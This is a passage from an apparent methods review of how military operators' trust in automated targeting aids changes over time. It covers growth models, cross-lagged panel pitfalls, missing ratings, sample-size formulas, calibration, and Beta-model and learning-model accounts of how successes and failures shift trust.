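The researcher has to know when the break happened. Singer and Willett, quoted in *Modeling Discontinuous and Nonlinear Change*, add that there should be a reason to expect one. Searching the curves for a drop and then testing that same drop makes chance dips look like breakdowns. In the field, operators experience failures in different weeks, and Bliese, in *Create Coding Matrix for Discontinuous Growth Model*, provides software that sets up the predictors for each person. This does not work for someone whose failure came before or at their first rating, because there is no earlier trust rating for comparison.

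Staggered failures help distinguish the effect of a failure on trust from the effects of other events. If everyone's aid fails in week 5 and a new commander arrives that same week, no model can separate the two causes. If some operators instead see a failure in week 3 and others in week 6, the commander's arrival cannot explain both drops. The next section covers models that predict trust from every success and failure, which do not require a single break point.

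### Change within a person and differences between people

Suppose two operators work through a quiet week and a busy one. In the busy week, both accept more of the aid's markings unchecked because they are short of time, but they also trust it less because they run into more of its mistakes.

| | Trust, quiet week | Accepted unchecked | Trust, busy week | Accepted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
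| First operator | 3 | 20% | 2 | 30% |
| Second operator | 6 | 60% | 5 | 70% |

Across the four pairs of numbers, trust and unchecked acceptance have a correlation of 0.84. The operator who trusts the aid more accepts more of its markings without checking them, but each operator accepted more in the week when they trusted it less. The correlation reflects the difference between the two operators, so it doesn't show a commander that raising an operator's trust would raise their use of the aid.

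Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, repeats a medical example of the same reversal. People who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks, yet intense exercise can trigger one. Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, shows that a correlation from a single wave is a weighted sum of the between-person and within-person correlations, which researchers cannot separate using that wave alone.

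Repeated ratings make this separation simple. The researcher replaces each rating with two numbers, the person's own average and that week's departure from it, and enters both in the model. The coefficient for the average describes differences between people, and the coefficient for the departure describes change within them. This would have answered the doubt about the drone study by Hartzler and colleagues. If participants accepted more advice unread when their own trust was above its usual level, the departures would predict how much advice they accepted unread. If a few trusting participants produced the pattern, only the averages would predict it.

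### Does trust drive use, or use drive trust?

One wave of data cannot settle whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. In *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026), a survey of 1,254 students, faculty and administrative staff, trust predicted the use of AI with a coefficient of 0.106, and use predicted trust with one of 0.108.

When there are several waves, researchers can ask which came first. Their usual tool has been the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each variable from the earlier values of both:

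trust now = constant + p × earlier trust + q × earlier use + error

use now = constant + r × earlier use + s × earlier trust + error

A large q suggests that use drives trust, and a large s suggests the reverse. Usami cites a review of 270 articles in which this model made up more than 90 percent of the models used for such two-way relations.

The model can show effects that do not exist. Suppose that each operator has their own stable levels of trust and use, and that neither affects the other. The two levels correlate at 0.6, perhaps because people who like technology are high on both. Weekly scores vary randomly around these levels, which account for half of the variation in trust ratings and 80 percent of the variation in use. The model would then estimate a standardised effect of 0.22 for use on trust and 0.09 for trust on use. With 500 operators, both would usually be statistically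 significant, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that use mainly drives trust.

This happens because one rating is a noisy measure of how much an operator generally trusts the aid. Her earlier use of the aid is further evidence of that general trust, so it improves the prediction of her next rating without having caused it. Use appears to be the stronger cause only because trust ratings are noisier than measures of use, so earlier ratings leave more for use to predict.

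Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that stable differences can mislead researchers about whether an effect exists, which effect is stronger and even whether it is positive or negative. Their alternative, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, divides each score into three parts:

score = group average at that wave + the person's stable difference from it + that wave's deviation

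The lagged equations then apply only to the deviations. In the invented case, the deviations are random, so both effects would be about zero. The model tests whether an operator who trusts the aid more than she usually does later uses it more than she usually does, and it needs at least three waves of data.

Defenders of the older model object that many theories are about lasting differences between people, which the newer model removes before estimating any effect. Hamaker (2023) replies in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* that researchers should be clearer about their question and the timescale of the process, and consider other designs. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, reports simulations in which the older model, under realistic assumptions, was very likely to indicate effects that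 did not exist. Armed forces usually need to know whether changing an operator's trust would change what that operator does. This concerns change within a person, so the newer model is the better default.

How to interpret a published result depends on the statistical model used. Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed American employees three times and, using a cross-lagged panel model, report that calculative trust in AI leads to cognitive trust, which leads to affective trust. Stable differences between employees could produce the same sequence unless the model separates them out. *Re-assessing the Dynamics of News Use and Trust* used random intercepts to separate out such differences among 1,294 people surveyed in four waves around the 2022 French election, and still found that trust in a news outlet reinforced its use. This is better evidence that trust can drive use, although choosing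 a news outlet is very different from relying on a targeting aid under orders.

The random-intercept model assumes that each person's stable level of trust stays constant throughout the study, apart from changes the whole group shares. This is a serious weakness for research on new systems, because an operator whose trust is still forming has no stable level yet. If the sergeant's trust climbs steadily while others' does not, the model treats her climb as a series of deviations and may link it to whatever else was rising at the time. Adding individual slopes helps but requires more waves of data.

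The model also does not remove causes that change from week to week. A rise in workload can increase use and lower trust even if neither affects the other. *Causal Effects of Time-Varying Exposures* (Mulder, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) compares this family of models with marginal structural models, which reweight the data to balance measured causes such as workload. That works only if the researcher recorded the workload. Rohrer and Murayama (2023) recommend defining the effect of interest before choosing the design or the model. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a week of lower trust affects use the following week will learn little from ratings six months apart.

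### Whether the questions keep their meaning

All these models assume that people answer the questions in the same way at every wave. This property is called measurement invariance, and researchers test it for a questionnaire by adding three requirements in turn:

- The statements form the same groups at every wave, such as trust and distrust.
- Each statement is as closely tied to the underlying attitude at every wave.
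- People with the same underlying trust give the same answer to each statement at every wave.

Average scores are comparable over time only if all three hold. The familiarity statement in the Jian checklist probably fails the last. The researcher can drop such a statement, or let its typical answer shift between waves while keeping the typical answers to the other statements fixed.

The case for scoring trust and distrust separately also applies to other scales with several parts. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) tested a ten-item scale on 934 people and found that those who used AI more often tended to have higher total scores. But when the analysis included all three subscales, one of them was negatively related to use. A total score could stay the same between two waves even if the subscales moved in opposite directions.

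Researchers cannot test a single rating in this way. If the corporal tries a much better aid on a course and then rates his old one 3 instead of 5, he may have lost trust in it, or he may have raised his standard for a 5. Giving a full questionnaire at the first and last waves lets researchers check at least once whether the meaning has shifted. Asking him what he now expects the aid to get right also helps.

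### Ratings that go missing because of trust

Suppose 100 operators rate an aid, half of them at 5 and half at 3, and their ratings never change. By the second wave, 10 percent of those who rated it 5 and 50 percent of those who rated it 3 have stopped answering. The average among those still answering rises from 4.0 to 4.29, about the same as the unit's gain between weeks 0 and 8 in the eight-week example.

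Comparisons of percentages have the same problem when the sample changes. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of respondents who called it cheating to use AI for an academic thesis fell from 67 percent (14 of 21) in the first wave to 39 percent (14 of 36) in the second, then rose to 70 percent (16 of 23) in the third. The number who called it cheating was the same in the first two waves, so new respondents may account for the whole drop.

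A growth model correctly gives a slope of zero for the 100 operators, because it keeps the first ratings of those who left and estimates the slope from change within people. More generally, the model works when earlier ratings, or other information in the model, explain who goes missing. Postings unrelated to trust are even less of a problem, though they shrink the sample.

Missing ratings are hardest to handle when an operator stops answering because of a change that no rating recorded. If the corporal had been so angry about the missed column that he refused every questionnaire after day 4, his record would contain two ratings of 6 and nothing later. A growth model would treat his later trust as similar to that of other operators who started with the same ratings. His logs might show that he had stopped accepting the aid's markings, which is another reason to keep logs.

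No statistical test can rule out that the missing ratings were lower than the model predicts, but a researcher can check how much this would matter. She fills in the missing ratings with the model's predictions, then repeats the analysis with those values lowered by half a point, one point and two points. If the conclusion still holds at two points, missing ratings are unlikely to have produced it. If it disappears at half a point, she should report that.

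Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who finished their study. Of the 1,107 who completed the first session, 108 dropped out, at similar rates in all three groups, so the comparison between groups is fairly safe. The finishers came to see the chatbot as more competent, by 0.14 points per session, but the people who dropped out might not have done so.

### How many people and how many waves

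Burns and Gerow cite a minimum of three waves for a growth model and a recommended minimum of 100 people. The number that a particular study needs depends on the slope it is trying to detect. For an average slope, a rough formula is:

N = 7.85 × (V + E ÷ S) ÷ B²

N is the number of people, and B is the average slope. V is the variance of people's individual slopes, and E is the variance of ratings around each person's line. S measures how spread out the waves are and is the sum of their squared distances from the middle of the schedule. The factor 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the slope at the usual 5 percent significance level.

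Suppose the average slope is 0.1 points a week, individual slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2, and ratings scatter around each line with a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Ratings in weeks | Number of ratings | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 283 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 132 |
| 0, 4, 8 | 3 | 48 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 44 |
| 0 to 8, every week | 9 | 40 |

Spreading three ratings over eight weeks instead of two reduces the number of participants needed by more than four-fifths. Tripling the number of ratings within the eight weeks reduces it by only eight more people. Frequent ratings are still useful because they show when trust broke down, but they are a poor substitute for a longer study.

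The second row is the recovery period in the worked example. A study with 40 people could detect steady growth of 0.1 a week over the full eight weeks, but it would probably miss a recovery at the same rate after the failure. When a small study reports that trust "did not recover", the researcher may simply have stopped measuring too soon.

Comparing two groups takes more people, about 80 in each to detect a difference of 0.1 between their slopes with nine weekly ratings. Studies of crews also need more people, because crew members influence each other. If crews have four members whose slopes correlate at 0.2, the study needs 1.6 times as many people. With only the 17 aviators whom Ranes and colleagues tested, a researcher could detect an average slope only if it were about 0.16 or steeper, even with nine weekly ratings.

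For more complicated designs, researchers simulate the study thousands of times and count how often the analysis finds the effect. Akbulut and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations and chose 380 people per group to have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Most military studies will recruit far fewer people, so researchers should state beforehand which slopes their sample is too small to detect.

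### Trust plotted against reliability

Rising trust is good news only if the machine's reliability justifies it. To judge that, the researcher needs to compare trust with the machine's reliability at each wave, but there is no agreed way to convert a trust rating of 5 out of 7 into a percentage. A simple solution is to add a question at every wave, "Out of the next 100 markings, how many do you expect to be correct?" This measures a belief about performance, which is narrower than trust, so it can't replace the trust rating.

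Suppose one operator answers as follows while the aid gradually gets worse, perhaps because the exercise moves from open ground into woodland.

| Week | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected correct | 60% | 66% | 72% | 78% | 84% |
| Actually correct | 80% | 78% | 72% | 70% | 68% |
| Gap in percentage points | −20 | −12 | 0 | +8 | +16 |

Her expectations rise in a straight line, so a growth model fitted to them alone would estimate a steady gain of 3 points a week. On a graph that also shows the aid's record, the two lines cross in week 4. Her calibration improved until then, after which each further gain in her expectations increased her overtrust.

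The graph should show each operator's gap as well as the group's average. If one operator expects 20 points too much and another 20 points too little, the average gap is zero even though neither is well calibrated. Averaging the absolute gaps avoids this problem but doesn't show whether the group overtrusts or undertrusts.

A second graph shows reliability on the horizontal axis and the operator's expectation on the vertical, with one point per wave. Perfectly calibrated answers lie on the diagonal. If the points form a nearly flat line, the operator's expectations hardly respond to the machine's performance, which Lee and See call poor resolution. In the example, the line slopes downwards because the operator expected most when the aid performed worst.

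The reliability figure is an estimate. If someone checks 50 markings in a week and 80 percent are correct, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70 to 90 percent, so a gap of 8 points in one week may be chance. The check must also cover the cases that the operator faced. An aid that is right 95 percent of the time on open roads and 60 percent of the time under trees may average 80 percent across the brigade, but an operator who spends the month watching a forest should expect 60 percent.

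## How each success or failure changes trust, and whether early ones count more

A growth model describes how trust changes over time but doesn't explain why. To predict how far the corporal's trust will fall after the aid's next miss, a researcher needs a rule for how much each success or failure changes trust. Researchers have written such rules since the early 1990s, but they differ in how much the order of events matters. If an aid makes ten mistakes during an exercise, under one rule the mistakes of the last few days lower final trust the most, while under another only the number of mistakes matters. Some experiments suggest instead that what the operator sees first has a lasting effect.

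### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray published the best-known early rule for how trust changes in 1992. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the experiment behind it in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Pump faults occurred on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and fell sharply after the faults.

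Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, print the resulting equation, which in words is:

trust now = φ₁ × trust on the last trial + A₁ × (performance now + φ₂ × performance on the last trial) + A₂ × (fault now + φ₃ × fault on the last trial) + random error

φ₁ is the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. If it is 0.9 and a fault has pushed trust down by two points, trust will still be about one point lower seven trials later, but only a tenth of a point lower after 28. Old events fade, so a recent fault counts for more than an early one.

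The rule is linear, which causes two problems. It can predict trust above the top of the scale, and it assumes a fault lowers trust by the same number of points on an operator's fifth trial as on her five-hundredth.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, replaced the linear rule with two running totals. One, α, grows with each success, and the other, β, grows with each failure:

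predicted trust = α ÷ (α + β)

after a success, α increases by wˢ; after a failure, β increases by wᶠ

Each person has their own starting α, starting β, success weight (wˢ) and failure weight (wᶠ). The model is named after the Beta distribution, a probability curve that runs from 0 to 1. The α and β totals set the shape of the curve, and predicted trust is the curve's average, so it always stays between 0 and 1.

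Take an operator with a success weight of 20, a failure weight of 50, and starting totals of 100 and 50.

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| After one success | 120 | 50 | 0.71 |
| After one failure instead | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| After ten successes | 300 | 50 | 0.86 |
| After ten successes and then a failure | 300 | 100 | 0.75 |

Guo and Yang designed the model to reproduce three findings from earlier experiments. Current trust depends on previous trust, because each outcome adds to the existing totals. Failures usually change trust more than successes do. Here, a failure at the start lowers trust by 0.17, while a success raises it by 0.04. Trust also stabilises with experience, because each new outcome is a smaller share of a growing total. After ten successes, a failure lowers trust by only 0.11.

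A failure after ten successes lowers trust less than a failure at the start, but recovery takes longer. The operator needs five successes to get back to 0.67 after the early failure and 15 to get back to 0.86 after the later one, because high trust requires many more successes than failures.

If reliability r stays constant, trust settles at:

r × wˢ ÷ (r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ)

This operator's trust settles near 0.78 when the aid is 90 percent reliable and near 0.48 when it is 70 percent reliable. If successes and failures counted equally, her trust would settle at the aid's reliability. Because failures count more, it stays below that level however long she uses the aid.

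Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat detection was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, in a session of about an hour. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang first used the other 38 people's data to find typical values for the four numbers. They then gave the model the person's first ten ratings and one in every ten after that.

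Guo and Yang's model had an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Lee and Moray's model had an error of 0.101, and a third model had an error of 0.139. However, Guo and Yang had modified both of these so that all three models used only the drones' record of successes and failures. They did not test the simplest prediction, that trust stays at the last reported rating. Most people's ratings settled during the hour, so that prediction might have been accurate too.

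When Guo and Yang lengthened the gap between trust ratings from 2 trials to 25 in the same test, the error rose from 0.059 to 0.085. A researcher who logs every outcome can therefore ask about trust much less often and lose some, but not most, of the accuracy.

### Why failures move trust further

The early evidence that failures count for more came from experiments in which each participant saw only one or two failures. Yang and colleagues found that failures still had a larger effect on trust than successes when failures were more frequent. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then gave them 40 trials in which they had to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, participants chose a picture, received a recommendation from an aid that was 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable, chose again, learned whether their final answer was correct, and rated their trust.

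The effect of each success or failure also depended on the participant's own answers. A failure lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong. It also lowered trust somewhat more when the participant had been right without help, though this difference was only marginally significant. A success raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong. If the corporal had spotted the missed column himself, the good outcome would have reduced his loss of trust, but seeing that he could do better than the aid would have increased it.

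Some of the imbalance comes from the scale itself, because high trust has more room to fall than to rise. In the Beta model, a failure moves trust further than an equally weighted success whenever trust is above 0.5. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) fitted the model to 130 people. In the largest group, 91 people whose trust the model predicted well, the average success weight (2.21) was slightly higher than the average failure weight (1.88). But their average starting trust was about 0.64, and at those values a failure would still move trust about one and a half times as far as a success. Finding bigger drops than gains therefore doesn't show that people give failures more weight. To show that, a researcher would have to compare people at the same distance from the two ends of the scale.

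### Whether the order matters

In the Beta model, final trust depends on how many successes and failures a person has seen, but not on their order. If two operators with the values from the worked example each receive ten recommendations, two of them wrong, they end with the same trust even if one sees the errors first and the other sees them last.

| Recommendations received | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
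|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, both failures first | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Trust, both failures last | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

Because they finish with the same totals, the model also predicts that they will respond identically to the next failure. Two people with equal trust can respond differently if one has much more experience. Totals of 100 and 50 give the same trust as totals of 1,000 and 500, but a failure lowers the first operator's trust from 0.67 to 0.50 and the second's only to 0.65.

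*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared eight learning models, including an order-free one of this kind, on data from 240 students who classified ships with an automated aid. After each of 120 to 160 classifications, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that it would be right the next time. In most of the experiments, the aid's reliability changed without warning, in one case from 90 to 30 percent and back.

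The best-fitting model was clear for 83 percent of the students. Among them, the order-free model fitted best for at most 9 percent in any condition. It fitted best for only 4 percent in the condition where reliability stayed at 75 percent throughout, so changes in reliability do not explain its poor result. Strickland and colleagues tested a version that gave successes and failures equal weight, unlike Guo and Yang's model. But the order-free model failed because the latest outcome had a much larger effect than older ones, and giving failures extra weight could not have produced that pattern.

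In the model that did best overall, a person keeps two estimates and moves each a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome. The fraction is small for the slow estimate and large for the fast one. The person normally answers with the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two are far apart.

In one of the conditions, for example, the average rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the average switch point was a gap of 31 percentage points. With these values, if a student who expects 80 percent reliability sees a failure, her slow estimate falls to 78 percent and her fast one to 52. The gap is 26 points, so she answers 78. After a second failure in a row, the estimates fall to 75 and 34, a gap of 41 points, so she answers 34. One success then narrows the gap enough that she answers 76. A run of failures can therefore cause a collapse that the same number of scattered failures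 would not.

Dekarske, Kong and Joshi also found that order mattered. In their study, 80 people searched a hidden grid for odd-looking circles alongside an autonomous searcher. The three searchers reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of the circles they found. One group worked with the searchers in a mixed order, and the other worked with a single searcher for 21 trials at a time. A model based only on the searcher's identity predicted trust on the next trial with an error of 0.097 in the mixed group and 0.062 in the other. Adding earlier ratings and earlier prediction errors to the model reduced its error to 0.067 and 0.048.

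However, the improvement barely carried over from one order to the other. The time-series model from the mixed group did slightly worse on the other group's data than the simple model did (0.067 against 0.062). Everyone in a group met the searchers in the same sequence, so earlier ratings may have helped partly because the model could use them to infer how far along the sequence a participant was. The study is good evidence that the schedule affects trust, but weaker evidence for any particular rule about how it does so.

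### Starting with a good aid or a bad one

A more direct test gives two groups the same successes and failures in opposite orders. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, had 98 people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange, with advice from an automated aid. For 53 of them, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent over six blocks of 50 trials. For the other 45, it fell from 100 to 50 percent. Over the 300 trials, the aid was right 225 times in both groups, so the Beta model predicts that they should finish with the same trust. With the weights and starting values from the worked example, it predicts:

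| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising reliability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Predicted trust | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Falling reliability | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted trust | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The group whose aid got worse started with high trust, which then declined roughly as predicted. But trust also declined in the group whose aid improved, although it was predicted to rise from the second block onwards.

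In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid whose reliability increased from 70 percent to 100 percent by the fourth block, and this time trust rose. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using an aid only once it is reliable enough, and suggest about 70 percent. But this aid was also more reliable overall, right 270 times out of 300 instead of 225, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting point. The people who started at 70 percent also trusted their aid less in the first block than those who started at 50 percent, which is hard to explain if a bad start destroys trust.

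A more basic problem is that nobody told the participants whether the aid was right, and with images split 51 to 49 between the two colours, they often could not tell for themselves. The Beta model assumes that people see each success and failure, but these participants may have been judging the aid by how often it agreed with them.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the two schedules with 80 people, again without feedback, but had participants give an answer before seeing the aid's advice and then let them change it. Trust did not change significantly in either group, and the groups did not differ. But when the aid disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer more often as its reliability rose and less often as it fell. They may have done this without noticing that the aid had changed,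 because when a very reliable aid disagrees with someone, that person is usually wrong and is probably less sure of the answer to begin with.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then put another 80 people through the same schedules, but this time told them the right answer after every trial. Those who started with the reliable aid trusted their aid more throughout, and neither group's trust changed significantly from block to block. By the last block, their aid was right only half the time while the other group's was always right, but they still tended to trust theirs more.

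Of these experiments, this one best tests whether early outcomes have a lasting effect, and its results contradict both the Beta model and a rule in which old events fade. The published test appears to treat each person's scores in the six blocks as independent, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence, but the difference between the groups would remain statistically significant even if each person's six scores were identical. It is harder to rule out that the groups differed before the experiment began, because participants gave their first rating only after ten trials.

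The practical risk is greatest when an aid starts well and then gets worse. Participants whose aid became less reliable lost more accuracy than those whose aid became more reliable gained. Holland and Neyedli suggest that starting with a good aid made participants less critical later. A unit that trains with an aid in open country and then deploys to a forest, where the aid works less well, would be in a similar position, though its members would have far more at stake than people judging colours online.

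### What a revised model would need

Strickland and colleagues found that the latest outcomes matter most, while Holland and Neyedli found that the first ones have a lasting effect. The two results may be compatible, because participants in the two studies answered different questions. An estimate of whether the next classification will be correct should depend on the last few. A rating of "I can trust the automated system", given every ten trials, may reflect a general opinion that formed early. Recent outcomes could then move trust up and down around a level set by early experience. A researcher could test this by asking both questions in the same study.

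The Beta model can give recent outcomes more weight if both totals shrink a little before each new outcome. If they shrink by 5 percent each time, the operator who saw both failures first ends at 0.67 instead of 0.63, and the one who saw them last ends at 0.59.

The change matters much more over a long posting. Consider an operator who has received 6,000 recommendations, six of them wrong. In the original model, her trust is 0.997, and another failure, however disastrous, lowers it by less than 0.001. With the shrinking totals, one failure after a long run of successes lowers her trust from almost 1.00 to about 0.88. Strickland and colleagues warn that if an enemy attack degrades an aid that has worked well for months, operators who weigh all their experience equally will be dangerously slow to notice.

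Shrinking the totals makes first impressions fade even faster, so a lasting effect needs a separate mechanism. The feedback loop that Lee and See describe could be that mechanism, because an operator put off by a bad start sees fewer of the aid's later successes. A model could include this loop by giving successes less weight when a log shows that the operator has stopped checking the aid's work.

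The weights should also depend on the kind of error and its consequences. In the Beta model, missing one truck lowers trust as much as missing a column. In Chung and Yang's least reliable condition, the threat detector was right on 62 of 100 trials, but only 8 of its 44 warnings were correct, compared with 54 of its 56 all-clear reports. An operator could sensibly ignore the warnings and believe the all-clears, and a single trust score would not show this.

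Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes that the machine's reliability is constant and that people learn outcomes immediately, neither of which is safe to assume in the field. A revised model would have to update trust when the operator learns of an outcome, which may be well after it occurs, and allow for outcomes the operator never learns.

### Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators

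A single rule for how trust changes may not suit everyone. Guo and Yang noticed that four of their 39 participants almost always reported very low trust, and that some others' ratings swung too widely for the Beta model to fit. Chung and Yang looked for the same patterns in 130 people over 100 trials. In each trial, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while searching drone images for people, helped by a detector that was 62 to 70 percent reliable. Chung and Yang sorted the participants into three groups by average trust and by the size of the Beta model's error.

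| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Average error of the model | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.243 |
| Followed the detector without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Checked the images themselves | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Tracking score (out of 1,000) | 695 | 562 | 712 |
| Detection score (out of 500) | 387 | 402 | 375 |

The Bayesian decision makers' trust followed the model, the disbelievers' stayed very low, and the oscillators' fluctuated widely. With such low trust, the disbelievers checked far more often, which hurt their tracking, but they did not detect significantly more threats.

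The evidence does not fully support the name of the largest group. The group consists of people with fairly high trust and small prediction errors, and Chung and Yang did not check whether another model would have fitted them better. When Strickland and colleagues compared models, they found that hardly anyone learned as the Beta model assumes, with the order of outcomes making no difference. The oscillators are people whose trust the model fails to predict. Some may have reacted strongly to every outcome, and others may have moved the slider carelessly.

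Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's type from a survey taken beforehand. The groups differed significantly on seven of 28 traits. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automation, while oscillators scored higher on extraversion, positive mood, intellect and belief in distinct gender roles. A decision tree using those traits predicted each person's type with 70 percent accuracy when tested on people left out of its training data.

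The tree's 70 percent accuracy is no better than labelling everyone a Bayesian decision maker, which would be right for 91 of the 130 participants. Chung and Yang report that the tree was fairly good at recognising disbelievers and oscillators, which labelling everyone the same way cannot do, but the held-out fifth of the sample would contain only about eight such people. They had also picked the seven traits using all 130 participants, including those in the test set. With 28 traits to compare, one or two should differ by chance, and none of the seven differences would remain significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons. Armed forces should not use these traits to select operators.

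Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, also found three groups, but different ones. They asked 51 people to supervise a team of simulated robots searching for survivors and to report whenever their trust rose or fell. Their model lets trust respond differently depending on whether the robots do better or worse than they have been doing. The "pessimistic" cluster, 33 percent of participants, lost trust quickly and regained it slowly. The "optimistic" cluster, 8 percent or about four people, did the opposite. The "ambivalent" cluster, the remaining 59 percent, fell in between.

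A pessimist in this sense is not necessarily a disbeliever, since someone can start with high trust and lose it quickly. In both studies most people fall into one large group, but the number of clusters was partly a subjective choice. Williams and colleagues stopped at three because a fourth cluster would have contained a single person. The fitted values for the pessimistic cluster are also odd, because they imply that trust falls when the robots do better, other things being equal. Those participants may have been responding to something the performance measure left out.

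### Whether the types would last for months

Williams and colleagues fitted their models to each person's first session and tested them on a second, after a 30-second rest. In the worst cases, the models for the pessimistic and optimistic clusters predicted the second session better than models fitted to individuals. They attribute this to people who responded differently in the two sessions. If some people's patterns changed within one sitting, there is little reason to assume they would hold through a six-month posting.

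The disbelievers might change most with longer use. On average, they started with totals of about 72 for success and 335 for failure, and each success added only 0.43 to the success total. Their trust would need about 610 successes to rise from 0.18 to 0.50, which could not happen in 100 trials with a detector that was wrong a third of the time. An operator who received 50 recommendations a day from a nearly perfect aid would reach 0.50 in under two weeks, provided that her weights for success and failure stayed the same and she kept observing what the aid did.

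To find out whether the types are stable, a researcher could give the same people the same task twice, a few months apart, and measure what percentage fall into the same group both times. The researcher would need to compare that result with the roughly 54 percent who would match by chance, because seven people in ten belong to one group.

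## Whether novelty wears off over days, weeks and months of use

Suppose a brigade introduces the vehicle-marking aid and asks its operators to rate their trust every week. Average trust climbs from 4.0 to 4.8 in three weeks and then stays level. The operators may have been wary of the new system and then got used to it, but three other processes can produce the same curve, and two of them should worry the brigade's commander.

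### Four explanations for one curve

A novelty effect is a change in attitude or use that arises because a system is new and fades as it becomes familiar. It can raise or lower trust. An operator unsettled by an unfamiliar screen starts with low trust that rises as the feeling passes, while one who enjoys new technology may start with high trust that later falls.

The operators may instead have learned what the aid can do. If it works better than they expected, their trust should rise until it matches the aid's record and then stop. Or they may have become complacent, checking the aid's markings less than its reliability justifies. Someone who rarely checks finds few errors, so they have little reason to lower their rating. It may also be that nobody changed their mind, and the average rose through attrition because dissatisfied operators stopped answering.

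| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Fading novelty | Trust changes in the same way whether the aid works well or badly, and a redesigned screen starts the change again |
| Learning | Operators' forecasts of the aid's accuracy move closer to its record |
| Complacency | Operators check less even where the aid often errs, and miss more errors |
| Dropout | The rise disappears when the researcher counts only operators who answered every week |

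Operators may check an aid less over time because they have learned when it is reliable or because they have become complacent. Suppose the aid is right 98 percent of the time on open ground and 70 percent under trees. An operator who has learned this will check less on open ground but keep checking under trees, whereas a complacent operator will check less in both places. Researchers therefore need to log where operators check as well as how often. In an exercise where a mistake can do no harm, they can also plant a few errors and count how many operators catch them.

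Staggering the start also helps. If half the companies get the aid in week 0 and the rest in week 4, a single outside event cannot explain a rise after each start.

*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) briefly reviews research on large displays, virtual-reality lessons and other interactive technology. This research suggests that novelty effects are strongest just after a system arrives or changes, and that engagement often surges and then settles. In the paper's own study, six blind people used a guide robot in a museum in three sessions over three weeks. At first, participants pressed the button for a description of their surroundings out of curiosity, but later they pressed it when they wanted particular information. They also increasingly let the robot ask people to move in noisy places, while speaking for themselves in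 quiet ones. A count of button presses alone could not have separated the participants' fading curiosity from their growing skill.

### Five drives through a simulated city

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, studied 45 people in a driving simulator. The car steered and controlled its own speed, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Each person made five 25-minute drives over 9 to 13 days, with one or two days between drives. They rated their trust before and after every drive. The researchers asked them to imagine they were going home after a busy day at work, and left a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach. The car warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any thirty.

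The first experiment started with 30 people, but three missed an appointment and technical problems spoiled the data of five more, leaving 22. The car handled every situation without help until near the end of the last drive. Average trust tended to rise a little during each drive and fall a little before the next, and both changes became smaller from one drive to the next. People began the fourth and fifth drives with significantly more trust than they had before the first.

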